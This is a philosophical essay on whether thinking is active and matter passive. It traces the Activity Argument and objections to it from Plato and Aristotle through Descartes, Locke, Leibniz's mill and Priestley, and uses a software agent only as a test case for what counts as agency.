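# Active and passive conceptions of the mind, and whether a thinker must be an agent rather than a mechanism

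## What active, passive, mechanism and agent mean

In the philosophy of mind, the contrast between activity and passivity concerns whether a mind does its thinking or thinking happens in it. Working out a sum seems like something a person does, while having a tune stuck in one's head does not. A long line of philosophers held that minds act while bodies only pass on the pushes they receive, and many of them concluded that nothing consisting purely of bodies could think. If they were right, no machine can think, whatever its design. Stewart Duncan (2016), in *Materialism and the Activity of Matter in Seventeenth-Century European Philosophy*, calls the most compact version of their reasoning the Activity Argument: thinking is active, matter is passive, and passive things cannot add up to an active one, so no mind consists of matter.

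"Active" has at least four meanings, and a mind or a machine can be active in one sense and passive in another.

### Aristotle's and Descartes's definitions

The vocabulary goes back to Book IX of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. He defines a power to act as a source of change in another thing, or in the thing itself considered as other. (The second case includes a doctor who treats her own illness, since she acts as doctor on herself as patient.) The matching power to undergo change is in the thing that changes. Oily things can burn, and things that yield in a certain way can be crushed, because of something in their own matter. So for Aristotle a passive thing contributes a capacity of its own to the change and is not simply inert. He thinks that the two powers are one in one sense and two in another. They are two because they are in different things. Heat is in what heats and the art of building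 is in the builder, while the capacity to burn is in what burns. He also says that a thing cannot act on itself in so far as it is a natural unity, which makes it harder to hold that the mind is a simple self-mover.

Aristotle then applied the pair to the mind. In a half-page of *De Anima* (III.5), he describes one sort of mind that becomes all things and another that produces all things. The productive mind works as a craft works on its material, or as light makes colours actual that were only potential in the dark. Readers mostly agree on this much. Christopher Shields, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Active Mind of De Anima iii 5*, finds four ways to read the closing words alone, and he thinks the text cannot settle whether Aristotle means the human mind or a divine one. Still, the line between active and passive clearly falls within the mind. Aristotle's pair does not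 by itself put minds on one side and bodies on the other, since heat has a power to act and one sort of mind is passive.

René Descartes begins *The Passions of the Soul* (1649) by saying that an action and a passion are always a single thing with two names. It is called an action with regard to whatever brings it about, and a passion with regard to whatever it happens to. When torchlight makes someone see, the body's action on the soul is the soul's passion. On this definition, whether an event is active depends on which of the two parties one means.

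Descartes divides thoughts into two kinds. Volitions are the soul's actions, because we experience them as coming directly from the soul and they seem to depend on nothing else. Perceptions are mostly its passions, because the soul receives them from the things they represent. Deliberately picturing an enchanted palace is an action because the will causes it, while an idle daydream is a passion because it comes from the chance motion of "animal spirits", the very fine, fast-moving parts of the blood that Descartes thought ran through the brain and nerves. A person who wills something also perceives that she wills it, so her soul is active in the willing and passive in the perceiving. Descartes holds that the two are really the same thing, and says people call it an action because that sounds better.

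### Mechanisms and agents

A mechanism is a system whose behaviour can be fully explained by its parts, their arrangement and the causes acting on them. Descartes's model is a watch, whose movement depends entirely on the strength of its spring and the layout of its wheels. He thought the living human body was also a mechanism, and said that it differs from a corpse as a wound watch differs from a broken one. One piece of his evidence is that your eyelids close against your will when a friend thrusts a hand towards your eyes, even if you know that he is joking and will not hit you. Descartes concludes that the body's machinery, rather than the soul, closes them. His contemporary Thomas Hobbes went further and explained perception, memory and reasoning by the motions of bodily parts, a position that Duncan calls mechanist materialism.

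A mechanism in this sense need not be passive, and the claim that all mechanisms are passive needs a separate argument. The definition also doesn't require cogs or metal, so a brain might well satisfy it.

An agent is a being or system that does things, rather than one in which things merely happen. Luca Ferrero (2022), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, treats doings and mere happenings as two basic categories, and points out that how we explain and appraise a thing depends on which category we have already put it in. Philosophers disagree widely about what else an agent needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* includes a very broad view, on which anything that causes a change in something else is an agent, so agents are virtually everywhere. It also describes a much narrower view, on which only beings that perform intentional actions, typically for reasons,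 are agents. Some philosophers think agency is essentially a power to initiate action, which an agent might use for no reason at all. Others point to simple organisms that seem to act without representing anything.

In *Agency*, Elisabeth Pacherie (2026) observes that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to say anything positive about more elementary agents. Her point is a useful check on quick verdicts about machines. A thermostat obviously does nothing like what a person does when she signs a contract, but that alone does not show that the thermostat does nothing.

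"Agent" and "mechanism" are therefore not opposites by definition. As far as the words go, one thing could be both.

### Four senses of "active"

**Beginning a change.** The Activity Argument uses this sense of "active" and "passive". As Duncan explains it, something is active if it can move or change itself, so that it is the ultimate finite source of the change ("finite" excludes God). Something is passive if it can only receive a change and pass it on. In Hobbes's theory of sight, for example, the object presses on the air, the air presses on the eye, and the pressure travels along the nerves. The object seems to start this process, but Hobbes thought that it too was passing on motion from its neighbours.

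**Being a process.** People also call thinking an activity to mean that it goes on, as digestion does, while a belief or a scar is a state that someone is in. This is a very weak sense. Matthew Boyle (2010), in a review of the collection *Mental Actions*, notes that the usual categories in the philosophy of mind, such as state, event and process, leave open whether an item is something the subject does or something that happens to her. Peter Geach argued that an act of judging has no duration. If he is right, judging is not strictly a process, and should count as one here only in the loose sense that it occurs.

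**The whole agent does it.** In this sense, the person herself must do the thing, rather than it merely going on in her or in a part of her. This involves her control over what happens and, usually, her responsibility for it.

**Reasons govern it.** Pamela Hieronymi, a contributor Boyle discusses, holds that a belief embodies the believer's answer to a question. Someone who believes that the shop is shut has settled whether it is shut, and she can change the belief by reconsidering that question. Hieronymi calls this evaluative control and contrasts it with managerial control, where a person works on her own attitude from outside, for example by rereading old letters to feel fonder of a friend. John Gibbons, in the same collection, adds a condition that matters for machines. An active thinker must be moved not only by a reason but also by the fact that she sees it as a reason.

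Something can be active in one of the last two senses without being active in the other. Antonia Peacocke, in *Mental Action*, argues that believing cannot be an action, because a belief is a state and no state is an action (Christine Korsgaard and Boyle disagree). Yet beliefs are answerable to evidence. If Peacocke is right, believing is active in the sense that reasons govern it, but not in the process or whole-agent sense.

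Five cases show how far the verdicts diverge. The last is a software agent, a program that receives an instruction in the evening, breaks it into steps, runs other programs, checks their output, and produces a result by morning.

| Case | Begins a change | Is a process | The whole agent does it | Reasons govern it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A struck billiard ball rolls | No | Yes | No | No |
| A thermostat turns on the heating | No, if the room's temperature counts as the start | Yes | No, on the narrow view of agency | No |
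| A person sneezes | No | Yes | No | No |
| A person adds 67 and 78 | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A software agent finishes a task overnight | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

Every entry in the second column is "yes", so calling thinking active in that sense does not distinguish it from a rolling ball. The ball is the clearest passive case in the other columns, though even it has some of Aristotle's power to act. It is a source of change in the next ball it hits, but it cannot start the series of collisions.

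The thermostat is harder to classify as active or passive than it looks. It passes on a change in the room's temperature, but the effect it triggers is much larger than that change and draws on power that was already available. Descartes's wound watch raises the same difficulty, since it contains the physical source of its movements. It is active only if we ignore the person who wound it. The strict version of the first sense counts that outside cause and any causes before it, so it is not obvious that anything in nature is active in this sense.

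A sneeze, like Descartes's blink, takes place in a person. Pepper may explain why she sneezed, but it was not her reason for sneezing. She did not weigh it in deciding whether to sneeze, and arguing with her would not have prevented it.

Adding 67 and 78 differs on just that point. Someone who gets 135 and then notices that she forgot to carry the one will change her answer to 145 because she sees that 135 is wrong. She also set herself the sum and kept her mind on it. Descartes and Hobbes would disagree about whether she began anything in the strict sense. Descartes would say that her volition came from her soul and from nothing else that she could detect. Hobbes would say that it was one more motion caused by earlier motions. The other three verdicts hold on either view, since she is still adding and still cares whether she gets it right.

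The software agent is the most disputed case. A person's instruction started it, which resembles the cue ball striking the next ball, but nobody specified the steps it then took. It may drop a plan when a check fails. A critic can accept that the failed check caused the new plan but deny that the program took the failure as a reason, which is Gibbons's condition. Whether there is a "whole agent" to do the task also depends on the theory of artificial agency, and these theories set very different standards.

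### Mental activity and mental action

The third sense needs a more precise statement, because the word "activity" obscures a distinction that Peacocke considers crucial. Mental activity can take place in a subsystem or part of the mind, whereas mental action is something a person does as a whole. Her example of mere activity is the way the visual system binds separate features, such as colour and shape, into the representation of one object. This happens in a person's mind, but the person does not control it, is not responsible for it and may not know that it occurs.

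Peacocke's examples of mental actions include adding 67 and 78, recalling one's last birthday party and attending to one's breath, provided the person does them intentionally. She contrasts these with feeling a tickle in the throat, "hearing" the same song over and over in imagination, forgetting the dishes and falling asleep. The song is as mental as the sum and may be more vivid, but the person hearing it would stop it if they could.

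On Peacocke's reading, many early modern philosophers described the activity of faculties such as sensation or understanding without describing anything recognisable as mental action. This matters for arguments about matter and thought, because "the understanding is active" does not entail that anybody is doing anything. Some of these philosophers did distinguish mental action from other mental activity. Hobbes, a thoroughgoing materialist, separated unguided trains of thought from those regulated by some desire or design, so drawing the distinction does not commit anyone to an immaterial mind.

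In *What Is ‘Mental Action’?*, Yair Levy doubts that mental action is a category worth having, because he questions the line between mental and bodily acts. Bodily movement doesn't distinguish them if the mind is physical, since silent thinking involves motions in the brain. The use of muscles doesn't distinguish them either, since turning one's visual attention to a rooftop uses the muscles of the eye. A person can also do a calculation on paper, and it is hard to say why adding 67 and 78 should become a different kind of act when she picks up a pencil. Levy may well be right about this, but his objection doesn't undermine the contrast between what a person does and what merely goes on in her, since that contrast applies to both mental and bodily acts.

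### Intention and intentionality

An intention is a commitment to doing something, or the aim with which someone does it. Intentionality is the property of being about something. Despite the similar words, a mental state can have intentionality without being an intention. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, but the believer need not intend anything. An intention to buy an umbrella has intentionality too, because it is about a purchase, but it also commits the person to making that purchase.

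The word "intentional" adds to the confusion because it has two uses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on agency, "intentionality" sometimes names what makes an action intentional, while "intentional mental states" are states with representational content, whether or not they involve a goal. Intentional action involves both ideas. For Peacocke, to act intentionally is to act on an idea of doing a certain kind of thing, which guides what happens and sets a standard of success for it. So an action can be intentional under one description but not another. For example, someone who turns on a light may alert a burglar she doesn't know is there, but she only turns on the light intentionally.

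For the software agent, aboutness and agency are separate questions. The text of its plan is about the task, at least in the way that any written sentence is about something, because people give the words their meaning. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, and it does not show that the program intends to finish the task. A lack of aboutness may not rule out agency either, since on some views, certain simple organisms act without representing anything.

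### The three claims

The case against thinking machines, put in these terms, consists of two premises and a conclusion:

1. Thinking is active.
2. No mechanism is active in that sense.
3. A thinker must therefore be an agent and not a mechanism.

Whether the first two claims are true depends largely on which sense of "active" is meant. If "active" means going through a process, the first claim is true and the second is false, as the billiard ball shows. If it means beginning a change, the second claim looks much stronger, but it is an open question whether anybody's thinking begins anything. In the whole-agent sense, the first claim is true of the sum but not of the song that will not stop, so it holds for only some thinking. The fourth sense suits judgement best, but whether a mechanism could respond to reasons as reasons remains in dispute. The third claim goes beyond the first two, which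 could show at most that a thinker is not a mechanism. If reasons can govern a belief without the believer doing anything, then being active in the fourth sense does not make a thinker an agent.

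## The argument that matter is passive and so cannot think

Duncan sets out the Activity Argument in four lines, which come to this:

1. Thinking is an activity, and a mind is active.
2. Matter is passive, and so are bodies.
3. Passive things cannot make up an active thing.
4. So bodies cannot make up a mind.

"Active" here means able to begin a change and not only to pass one on, and the argument is valid only if the word keeps this meaning throughout. The first premise therefore requires that a person's thinking start something that nothing else in nature started. It isn't enough that her thinking takes place over time or that she controls it.

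Much of the early dispute was about the second line, that matter is passive. Materialists had an obvious reason to deny it, but several philosophers who were not materialists denied it too, because of their views on physics.

### Plato's self-mover

The idea that souls start motion and bodies receive it is at least as old as Plato. In the *Phaedrus* (1914 translation), Socrates uses it to argue that the soul is immortal. He says that something moved by something else can stop moving, and then it stops living. Something that moves itself never stops, because it never leaves itself. It is also the beginning of motion for everything else that moves, and a beginning cannot have come from anything, or it would not be the beginning. It cannot perish either, because the heavens would then stop with nothing to start them again. Socrates identifies this self-mover with the soul. A body moved from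 outside has no soul, while a living creature's earthly body seems to move itself but gets its motion from the soul within it.

Plato's *Laws* (1926 translation) contains a longer version, which an unnamed Athenian presents as part of a case against atheism. He counts ten kinds of motion. The ninth belongs to things that move others only after something has moved them, and the tenth to things that move both themselves and others. He then says that the tenth should come first. If one thing changes a second and the second changes a third, nothing that got its motion from a predecessor can have been the first cause. And if everything in the universe came together and stood still, the first motion to arise would have to be self-motion, since nothing else would be moving to cause it. He adds that if we saw self-motion arise in something made of earth, water or fire, we would call it alive. Living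 things have souls, so he defines soul as the motion able to move itself. He concludes that soul is older than body, and that wishes, calculations and memories are older than length and depth.

Someone who thinks that things have always been in motion will not grant that there was a first mover. Even if there was one, it follows only that something moves itself, and that thing might be a body. The Athenian himself imagines self-motion arising in fire or water. If "soul" is just a name for the power of self-motion, then a flame that moved itself would have a soul by definition while still being a body. The Activity Argument requires the further premise that no body has this power of its own, which Plato assumes in these passages without argument.

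### Henry More on matter at rest

Henry More (1659) argues in *The Immortality of the Soul* that matter is not active of itself. He starts from the axiom that whatever a thing produces merely by existing must last as long as the thing does. It follows that something active of itself can no more stop acting than it can stop existing. Matter can come to rest, so it is not active of itself, and its motion must come from something else, which More calls spirit.

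More then answers the replies he expects from materialists. He holds that all matter is of one kind, so if any of it moved itself, all of it would, and to the same degree. The planets would then have thinned out long ago into something almost as fine as the ether, which he thought filled the heavens. A materialist might say that only some matter moves itself. More answers that the particles that drive a wind slow down, form clouds, fall as rain or snow, freeze, melt, evaporate and blow as wind again. As far as anyone can tell, the same matter moves at some times and rests at others.

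He adds a problem about collisions. When self-moving matter strikes matter that does not move itself, it either gives away some of its motion or doesn't. If it does, it could lose all its motion even though the whole cause of that motion, the matter itself, would still be there. If it doesn't, every collision adds motion to the world, and the world should have burnt up by now. A materialist might suggest that some matter has a built-in tendency to rest, which would prevent this. More thinks we would find such matter in gold or lead if we found it anywhere, but a moving lead bullet does not suddenly stop.

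These are good questions, and the one about collisions is ingenious, but the argument from rest has a weak first step. As Duncan points out, More seems to assume that a thing with an essential feature must always have that feature to some degree, and that rest is not itself a degree of motion. The first assumption is doubtful when the feature is a power. Gunpowder has the power to explode even while it sits in the barrel. More could answer that the powder needs a spark, so it is not active *of itself*. But a person in dreamless sleep is not thinking, and it may take a noise to wake her, so by the same standard her mind is not active of itself either.

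More could reply that the human soul, which he says has the power to organise matter into a human body, might be using that power while a person sleeps. But a materialist can similarly say that a stone's parts may move while the stone lies still. Walter Charleton, who brought Pierre Gassendi's theory of atoms to English readers, held in 1654 that all atoms are constantly in motion because of a faculty essential to them. Physics has since shown that he was right at least about the motion, as the molecules of a stone on the ground are never still.

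More also concedes that if God created matter with an immediate power of moving itself, it would be right to say that the matter moves itself, even though God would be the first cause of the motion. So even on More's view, self-moving matter is not a contradiction in terms. Much of his case against it depends on how winds, planets and bullets behave, and better physics could overturn that part.

### Cudworth and Locke on what bodies lack

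Ralph Cudworth, another Cambridge philosopher of the period, relied less on observation. In *The True Intellectual System of the Universe* (1678), he describes body as mere resisting bulk, with no energy or life inside it. He says it cannot even move itself, so it certainly cannot direct its own motion with any skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ralph Cudworth* (2021) explains that activity and passivity distinguish immaterial from material things in his system. An immaterial thing has an inner "self-activity" that can begin a movement or a thought, and body, as inert extension, by definition cannot. The second line of the argument therefore holds, but only because Cudworth has defined "body" to fit it. His definition doesn't settle whether the stuff inside our skulls is body in his sense. His answer to that question depends on whether Descartes's physics is right, because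 he took most of his conception of body from it.

Cudworth's more interesting objection to Hobbes was that if all mental activity were matter in motion, we could never stop the flow of our thoughts, concentrate, or turn our attention to anything. Since we can do these things, he inferred that some power other than matter is at work. Hobbes would have agreed that we can do them, since he too distinguished wandering thoughts from thoughts guided by a desire, but he took the desire to be another motion in the body. They disagree about whether one motion in a body can steer another. In a watch, the balance wheel controls how fast the spring unwinds, although neither part could have started the watch. This is a very modest sort of steering, and Cudworth could fairly credit it to the watchmaker. Still, it shows that a part can regulate motion without starting it, so matter's inability to move itself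 would not imply that it cannot direct motion.

Cudworth believed in a "plastic nature", an immaterial force that shapes plants and animals on God's behalf. It is not aware of what it is doing and sometimes makes mistakes. So even on his view, a thing can be active, and begin changes, without consciously thinking about them.

John Locke's billiard ball is the best-known illustration of the passivity of bodies. In the chapter on power in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he says that a ball struck with a cue merely undergoes its motion. When it hits a second ball, it passes on motion that it received, and loses as much as the other gains. Locke argues that we see bodies transfer motion but never see them produce any. Our own minds, he thinks, give us a much clearer idea of a power to begin something, because we find that we can start or stop a thought, or a movement of the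 body, by willing it.

Locke is explaining where we get our idea of a power, and we could get our best idea of it from our own minds even if other things had it too. Duncan notes that Locke allows in the same chapter that matter might have some active powers, though he seems to doubt that it does. Locke is firmer in Book IV, where he argues for the existence of God and calls matter "a dead inactive Lump" that could not produce motion in itself, let alone thought. Duncan suggests reading this as two arguments. The first is that matter alone cannot produce motion. The second is that matter could not produce thought even if something else supplied the motion. Only the first depends on matter's being passive, so a materialist who refutes it must still answer the second.

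### Berkeley's inert ideas

George Berkeley agreed that only minds act, but he denied that matter exists. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he argues that the things we perceive are ideas, which exist only in minds. An idea contains only what we perceive in it, and we perceive no power in our ideas of shape, colour or motion, so one idea cannot produce or alter another. Yet our ideas keep changing, and something must cause the changes. Since the cause cannot be an idea or matter, Berkeley concludes that it is an active substance without a body, which he calls a spirit.

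We can't normally infer that a thing has no power from the fact that we perceive none in it. I can look at an unlit match without perceiving its power to burn. Berkeley can make the inference because he thinks that ideas have only the features we perceive in them. Anyone who believes that the match is more than a collection of ideas will say that it may have powers nobody perceives, and Berkeley gives them no reason to think it is inert. His version of the second line therefore persuades only people who already accept his idealism, and they don't need it to refute materialism because they already deny that matter exists.

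### Thought and gravity as added powers

Locke himself gave the materialist a possible reply. He saw no contradiction in God's giving some suitably arranged systems of matter the power to perceive and think. As far as we can tell from our ideas of matter and thinking, he says, this is hardly more difficult to understand than God's joining an immaterial thinking substance to a body. He called giving matter such a power "superadding" a faculty to it. This requires more than arranging and moving the parts, which Hobbes thought was enough for thinking.

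Duncan thinks this gives Locke a ready reply to the Activity Argument. If God added thinking to a piece of matter, he would also be adding an active power. Matter in general could remain as passive as Cudworth says, with thinking matter as an exception. The reply is consistent, and it fits More's concession about matter that God made to move itself. It does not explain how the matter thinks, but Locke claims only that we cannot rule out thinking matter.

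Locke used gravity to argue that God could give matter the power to think. Wolf (2019), in *Clarke's Rejection of Superadded Gravity in the Clarke-Collins Correspondence*, quotes a letter to Edward Stillingfleet, Bishop of Worcester, in which Locke says that bodies attract each other in ways he cannot conceive. Locke took this to show that God can give bodies powers beyond anything we could work out from our idea of body, and that God has already done so.

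Isaac Newton's theory of gravity was awkward for anyone who believed in passive matter, because it held that every particle attracts every other, even across millions of miles, with no visible push. Newton insisted that by "attraction" he meant only that bodies tend to approach one another, whatever the cause. That left his followers to find the cause, and Wolf distinguishes five positions among them. Samuel Clarke thought God himself moves the bodies at every moment. Locke thought God had given matter the power once and then left it to act. Roger Cotes, who edited the second edition of Newton's *Principia*, placed gravity among the basic properties of bodies, alongside extension and impenetrability. Others appealed to an ether that fills all space, and some declined to guess. On Locke's view and on Cotes's, a falling stone exercises a power of its own.

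Clarke rejected both. He thought matter too "dull and lifeless" to have any powers, and as Wolf explains, he took gravity to be the effect of a force, not a power that God could put into a stone. He also had a religious reason, since he used gravity as evidence that God continually acts in the world. (Whether matter can think was the main subject of his published exchange with Anthony Collins.) But a stone that God gave the power to fall would fall exactly like a stone that God pushes down at each instant. Wolf grants that the two accounts are observationally equivalent, though he thinks Clarke had coherent metaphysical grounds for choosing between them. If they are equivalent, watching stones fall cannot establish that matter is passive. Clarke has to argue for that from the nature of matter and powers, and Cotes had a different view of matter.

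### Matter that is active by nature

Some philosophers went further than Locke and held that matter is active without any special gift. G. W. Leibniz accepted the Activity Argument but also believed that bodies are active. In 1710, he wrote that perception cannot come from "bare matter", since it consists in some action. But he had complained for years that Descartes and Hobbes had left force out of their accounts of bodies. He thought real bodies contain a striving that results in action unless something prevents it. The two claims are consistent if real bodies are not bare matter. Scholars still disagree about how bodies and matter fit into Leibniz's wider system, but his example shows that a person can reject the argument's second line, as a claim about actual bodies, and still oppose materialism.

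John Toland, by contrast, used the idea of active matter to defend materialism. He had been a materialist in Hobbes's style, and Duncan thinks that engaging with Leibniz changed his mind about whether matter is active, but not about whether it thinks. In *Letters to Serena* (1704), Toland says that activity belongs in the definition of matter. This lets him avoid the Activity Argument, because on his view there are no passive things that would have to add up to an active one.

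Toland gains surprisingly little else by making matter active. The activity he gives it is a tendency to move, which a stone has as much as a brain does. To explain why brains think and stones don't, he says, as Hobbes did, that the parts of a thinking thing have a certain structure and move in certain ways. Someone who can't see how moving parts produce a thought will hardly be satisfied to hear that the parts move of their own accord. This difficulty was Locke's second argument, and Toland's only answer to it is the one Hobbes already had.

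Margaret Cavendish had avoided this gap a generation earlier by making thought as basic as motion. In *Grounds of Natural Philosophy* (1668), she distinguishes matter that moves itself from matter that does not, and divides the self-moving kind into sensitive and rational matter. For her, thinking is a basic power of rational matter, not a result of how its parts fit together. Hobbes had explained perception by pressure and reaction in the body. Cavendish reverses this explanation, holding that bodies press and react as they do because their parts perceive.

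Cavendish's evidence is that nature produces distinct kinds of creature in a regular way. She thought that ignorant motion could only have produced confusion. This inference was more reasonable in 1668 than it is now. We can explain the very regular form of a snowflake by the shape of water molecules and the way they bond, without supposing that the molecules know anything.

Duncan objects that if all the parts of nature can think, then so can his dog, the dog's left ear, and the hair at the tip of the ear. The dog's thoughts are not simply the sum of its parts' thoughts. If the dog wants to go out, do all its parts want to go out, or only some, or none? Cavendish suggests at one point that the parts believe what the whole believes, since if nature as a whole believes in God, then so do its parts. We might then be able to infer some of the ear's beliefs from the dog's, but we still couldn't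 identify which of the countless thoughts in the ears, paws and hairs are the dog's. Cavendish avoids having to explain how thoughtless matter could produce thought, but she must still explain how many thinkers make up one, and it is not obvious that this is easier.

Joseph Priestley, the chemist and dissenting minister, made the most thorough attack on the idea that matter is passive in *Disquisitions Relating to Matter and Spirit* (1777). His opponents took matter to be solid, inert stuff. Priestley replied that we know bodies only by what they do. We call a table solid because it resists the hand, and resistance is the effect of a power of repulsion. A body also needs a power of attraction to hold its parts together and give it a shape. Without these two powers, nothing would remain that anyone could call matter. Priestley concluded that there is no inert stuff underneath, and so no reason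 to think that thought is too active to belong to a body.

Like Toland, Priestley has removed an objection without explaining thought, since pulling and pushing are not thinking. His positive reason for materialism was that, as far as we have observed, thought occurs only together with an organised brain and nervous system, and its condition depends on theirs. A believer in the soul can reply that a soul might need a working brain as a pianist needs a working piano. This dispute is about evidence, and Priestley's opponents could no longer settle it by asserting that matter is inert.

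### What a brain would have to do

Critics and defenders of passive matter often used different standards for activity, and which one we apply to a brain matters a great deal. One standard counts a thing as active only if it is the ultimate source of its own motion or energy. Some eighteenth-century physicians believed that animals meet this standard. *Matter, Mind and Active Principles in Mid Eighteenth-Century British Physiology* (Wright, 1985) describes how they took up Newton's view that friction and imperfect elasticity constantly use up the motion in the world, so "active principles" have to replace it. The Edinburgh physician Robert Whytt applied this view to the circulation of the blood. Stephen Hales had found that in each circuit the blood loses nine-tenths of the momentum it gets from the left ventricle of the heart. Whytt argued that inert matter could not make up this loss and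 that no machine can run for ever, so an immaterial principle must keep the animal going.

Whytt was right that the blood loses momentum, but he was wrong about what restores it. The heart does, using energy from food and oxygen. A living brain also depends on outside supplies, and if blood stops reaching it, the person loses consciousness within seconds. So a brain is not the ultimate source of its own activity. But the person doesn't seem to be the ultimate source of her activity either, since her thinking stops when the supply does. By this standard, the second line of the Activity Argument is true of brains, but we have no good reason to believe the first line, that thinking is active.

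An immaterial soul would not automatically pass the test. Whytt held that his principle feels a stimulus and then responds as necessarily as a balance tips towards the heavier weight. A soul that worked like that would pass on a change, much as the billiard ball does.

A defender of the argument might reply that being active means starting a change, wherever the energy comes from. By that standard, a radium atom would count as active, since on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics nothing triggers its decay at the moment it happens. Yet nobody thinks that radium is closer to having a mind than a brain is. Thomas Reid would deny that the atom does anything at all, because he reserved active power in the strict sense for beings with understanding and will.

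Suppose instead that a thing is active if it has powers of its own to produce effects. Then all matter is active, even the stone, because it attracts other bodies and resists them. The premise that whatever thinks is active becomes easy to believe, but the premise that matter is passive is false. This does little to support materialism, though, because a power that brains share with stones cannot be what makes brains think.

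There may be a better standard between the two. Cudworth's complaint that matter cannot *direct* its motion suggests counting a thing as active if it regulates its own changes, as someone does when she notices that her mind has wandered and returns to the sum she was doing. A single particle does nothing like this. But regulation usually depends on how parts work together, even in a watch, so the passivity of each particle does not show that a brain is passive. To show that, a defender of the argument has to rely on the third line, that passive things cannot make up an active one.

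## Whether passive parts can make an active whole

The claim that passive things cannot make up an active one threatens Hobbes's position more than anyone's. He agreed that bodies only receive motion and pass it on, but he also thought that living human bodies think purely because of how their parts move. He must therefore either accept that passive parts can make up an active whole or deny that thinking is active. Duncan thinks a follower of Hobbes could make either reply, and notes that Hobbes himself often seems to treat the mind as part of the mechanical world, working by action and reaction.

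In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes explains perception as pressure that travels inwards from an object to the brain and then the heart, which resists and presses back. This counter-pressure either is the sensation or produces it. Hobbes uses its outward direction to explain why a candle seems to be out in the room rather than inside the person looking at it. The person's memory of the candle is what remains of the same motion, which grows fainter as later perceptions obscure it.

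Only the counter-pressure in this account looks like something the perceiver does, and it is just a reaction. A cushion also presses back when someone sits on it, but it feels nothing. In *De Corpore* (1655), Hobbes admits that if sensation were only reaction, he could not refute people who think that all bodies sense. He answers that living creatures also have organs that retain the motion, which lets them remember. So a perceiver differs from a cushion in how its parts fit together, though each part is just as passive. But as Duncan observes, Hobbes never says exactly how a sensation depends on the motions.

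### Leibniz's mill

Leibniz argues in section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714) that no arrangement of mechanical parts could explain perception. He asks us to imagine a machine whose structure makes it think, sense and perceive, enlarged in proportion until we could walk into it as into a mill. Inside, he says, we would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explains a perception. He concludes that we should look for perception in a simple substance, one without parts, rather than in a machine.

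By "perception" Leibniz means any state, conscious or not, in which one thing represents many things. He imagines the machine enlarged only so that we can see its parts. In a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, he makes the same point by imagining eyes sharp enough to see the smallest parts of bodies, and says that a mill and a finer machine differ only in degree. Like most people at the time, he assumed that tiny bodies push each other by the same rules as large ones.

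On its own, the story proves very little. Crane, in *Leibniz and the Problem of Consciousness*, points out that the materialist's hypothesis is that parts pushing one another explain perception, so the materialist expects to find such parts. He borrows an analogy from John Searle. If you shrank until you could walk around inside a water molecule, you would find nothing to explain why water is wet, but water's molecular structure could still explain its wetness. Lodge (2014), in *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, agrees that the mill adds no premise of its own. Leibniz needs a reason to think that pushing could not explain perceiving. He doesn't give one in section 17, so his readers have looked for it in his other writings.

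### Unity, inexplicability and activity

Margaret Wilson thought the reason was the unity of consciousness. If someone sees green and smells cabbage at the same moment, both are parts of one experience, and a machine that handled colours in one place and smells in another would not explain that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* gives a similar argument. A perception represents a variety of things in a true unity. Nothing divisible is a true unity, and matter is infinitely divisible, so matter cannot perceive.

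Lodge objects to Wilson's version because section 17 concerns all perception, and Leibniz thought that much of it was unconscious. He suggests that Leibniz relied instead on his definition of perception, three sections earlier, as the representation of many things in a simple substance. A machine has parts, so by that definition it cannot perceive. Crane agrees, and takes the mill to illustrate what follows from the definition.

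Duncan, in *Leibniz’s Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, replies that no materialist would accept such a definition, and that Leibniz seems to argue for it in sections 16 and 17, so he can't also be assuming it there. Duncan thinks Leibniz is appealing to inexplicability. We think about the mill, agree that it contains nothing of the right sort to explain perception, and infer that perception does not arise naturally from machinery. The inference depends on Leibniz's belief that God would not create a world with inexplicable connections. On Duncan's account, the definition explains why Leibniz himself rejected materialism, but he appealed to inexplicability to persuade people who didn't share his system.

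That attempt faces a problem, because Leibniz had used the same reasoning about gravity. In the preface to his *New Essays*, shortly before the mill appears, he argues that matter cannot naturally attract other matter because nobody can conceive of a mechanical explanation of how it would. Duncan notes that Newton was, in a good sense, right about this and Leibniz wrong. The argument about minds might still succeed, but the failure of the one about gravity should make us less confident that we can tell what is inexplicable.

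Marleen Rozemond (2019), in *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think*, connects the mill directly to activity. She holds that Leibniz relied on the Cartesian view that every natural quality of a thing is a modification of its nature, or a particular way of having it. Roundness is a way of being extended, so an extended thing can be round. Perception is active and matter is passive, so perception cannot be a way of being material.

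Lodge found the same reasoning in several of Leibniz's texts. In one of them, from 1703, Leibniz told the Dutch physicist Burchard de Volder that modifications only limit a thing and never add to it, so no arrangement of a passive thing can make it active. In the letter to Bayle, Leibniz says that a surface never becomes a solid body, however often you fold it. He uses the comparison there to show how far a mirror's image is from a thought, but it also illustrates this point about arrangement.

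On Rozemond's reading, Leibniz uses the mill to defend the claim that passive things cannot make up an active one. Lodge thinks this reading fits the 1710 piece in which Leibniz denied perception to "bare matter", since a mill appears right after the denial. He doesn't think it fits the *Monadology*, where Leibniz mentions action only after drawing his conclusion. Section 17 is too short to settle who is right, but the argument is Leibniz's whichever reading is correct.

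Rozemond also finds traces of a different argument, about "internal action", which is something a thing does to itself rather than to another thing. Leibniz told Bayle that thought is an action of a thing on itself, and that shapes and motions could never be the basis of such an action. In a machine, each part pushes on another. A watch acts on itself only in the sense that its spring acts on its wheels. Even if the parts had forces of their own, each would still be acting on its neighbours. So this argument, unlike the one from passivity, would still hold if matter were active, as Toland and Priestley suggested it might be.

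But it needs a reason to believe that thinking is an internal action in so strict a sense. Leibniz told the philosopher Damaris Masham in 1704 that we know this from experience. When a woman adding 67 and 78 notices and corrects her mistake, she experiences herself correcting herself, but she can't tell from this experience whether one simple thing has acted on itself or one part of her brain has acted on another. Aristotle would also object, since he thought that a thing cannot act on itself in so far as it is a natural unity, and Leibniz thinks a mind does exactly that.

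### The charge of arguing from ignorance

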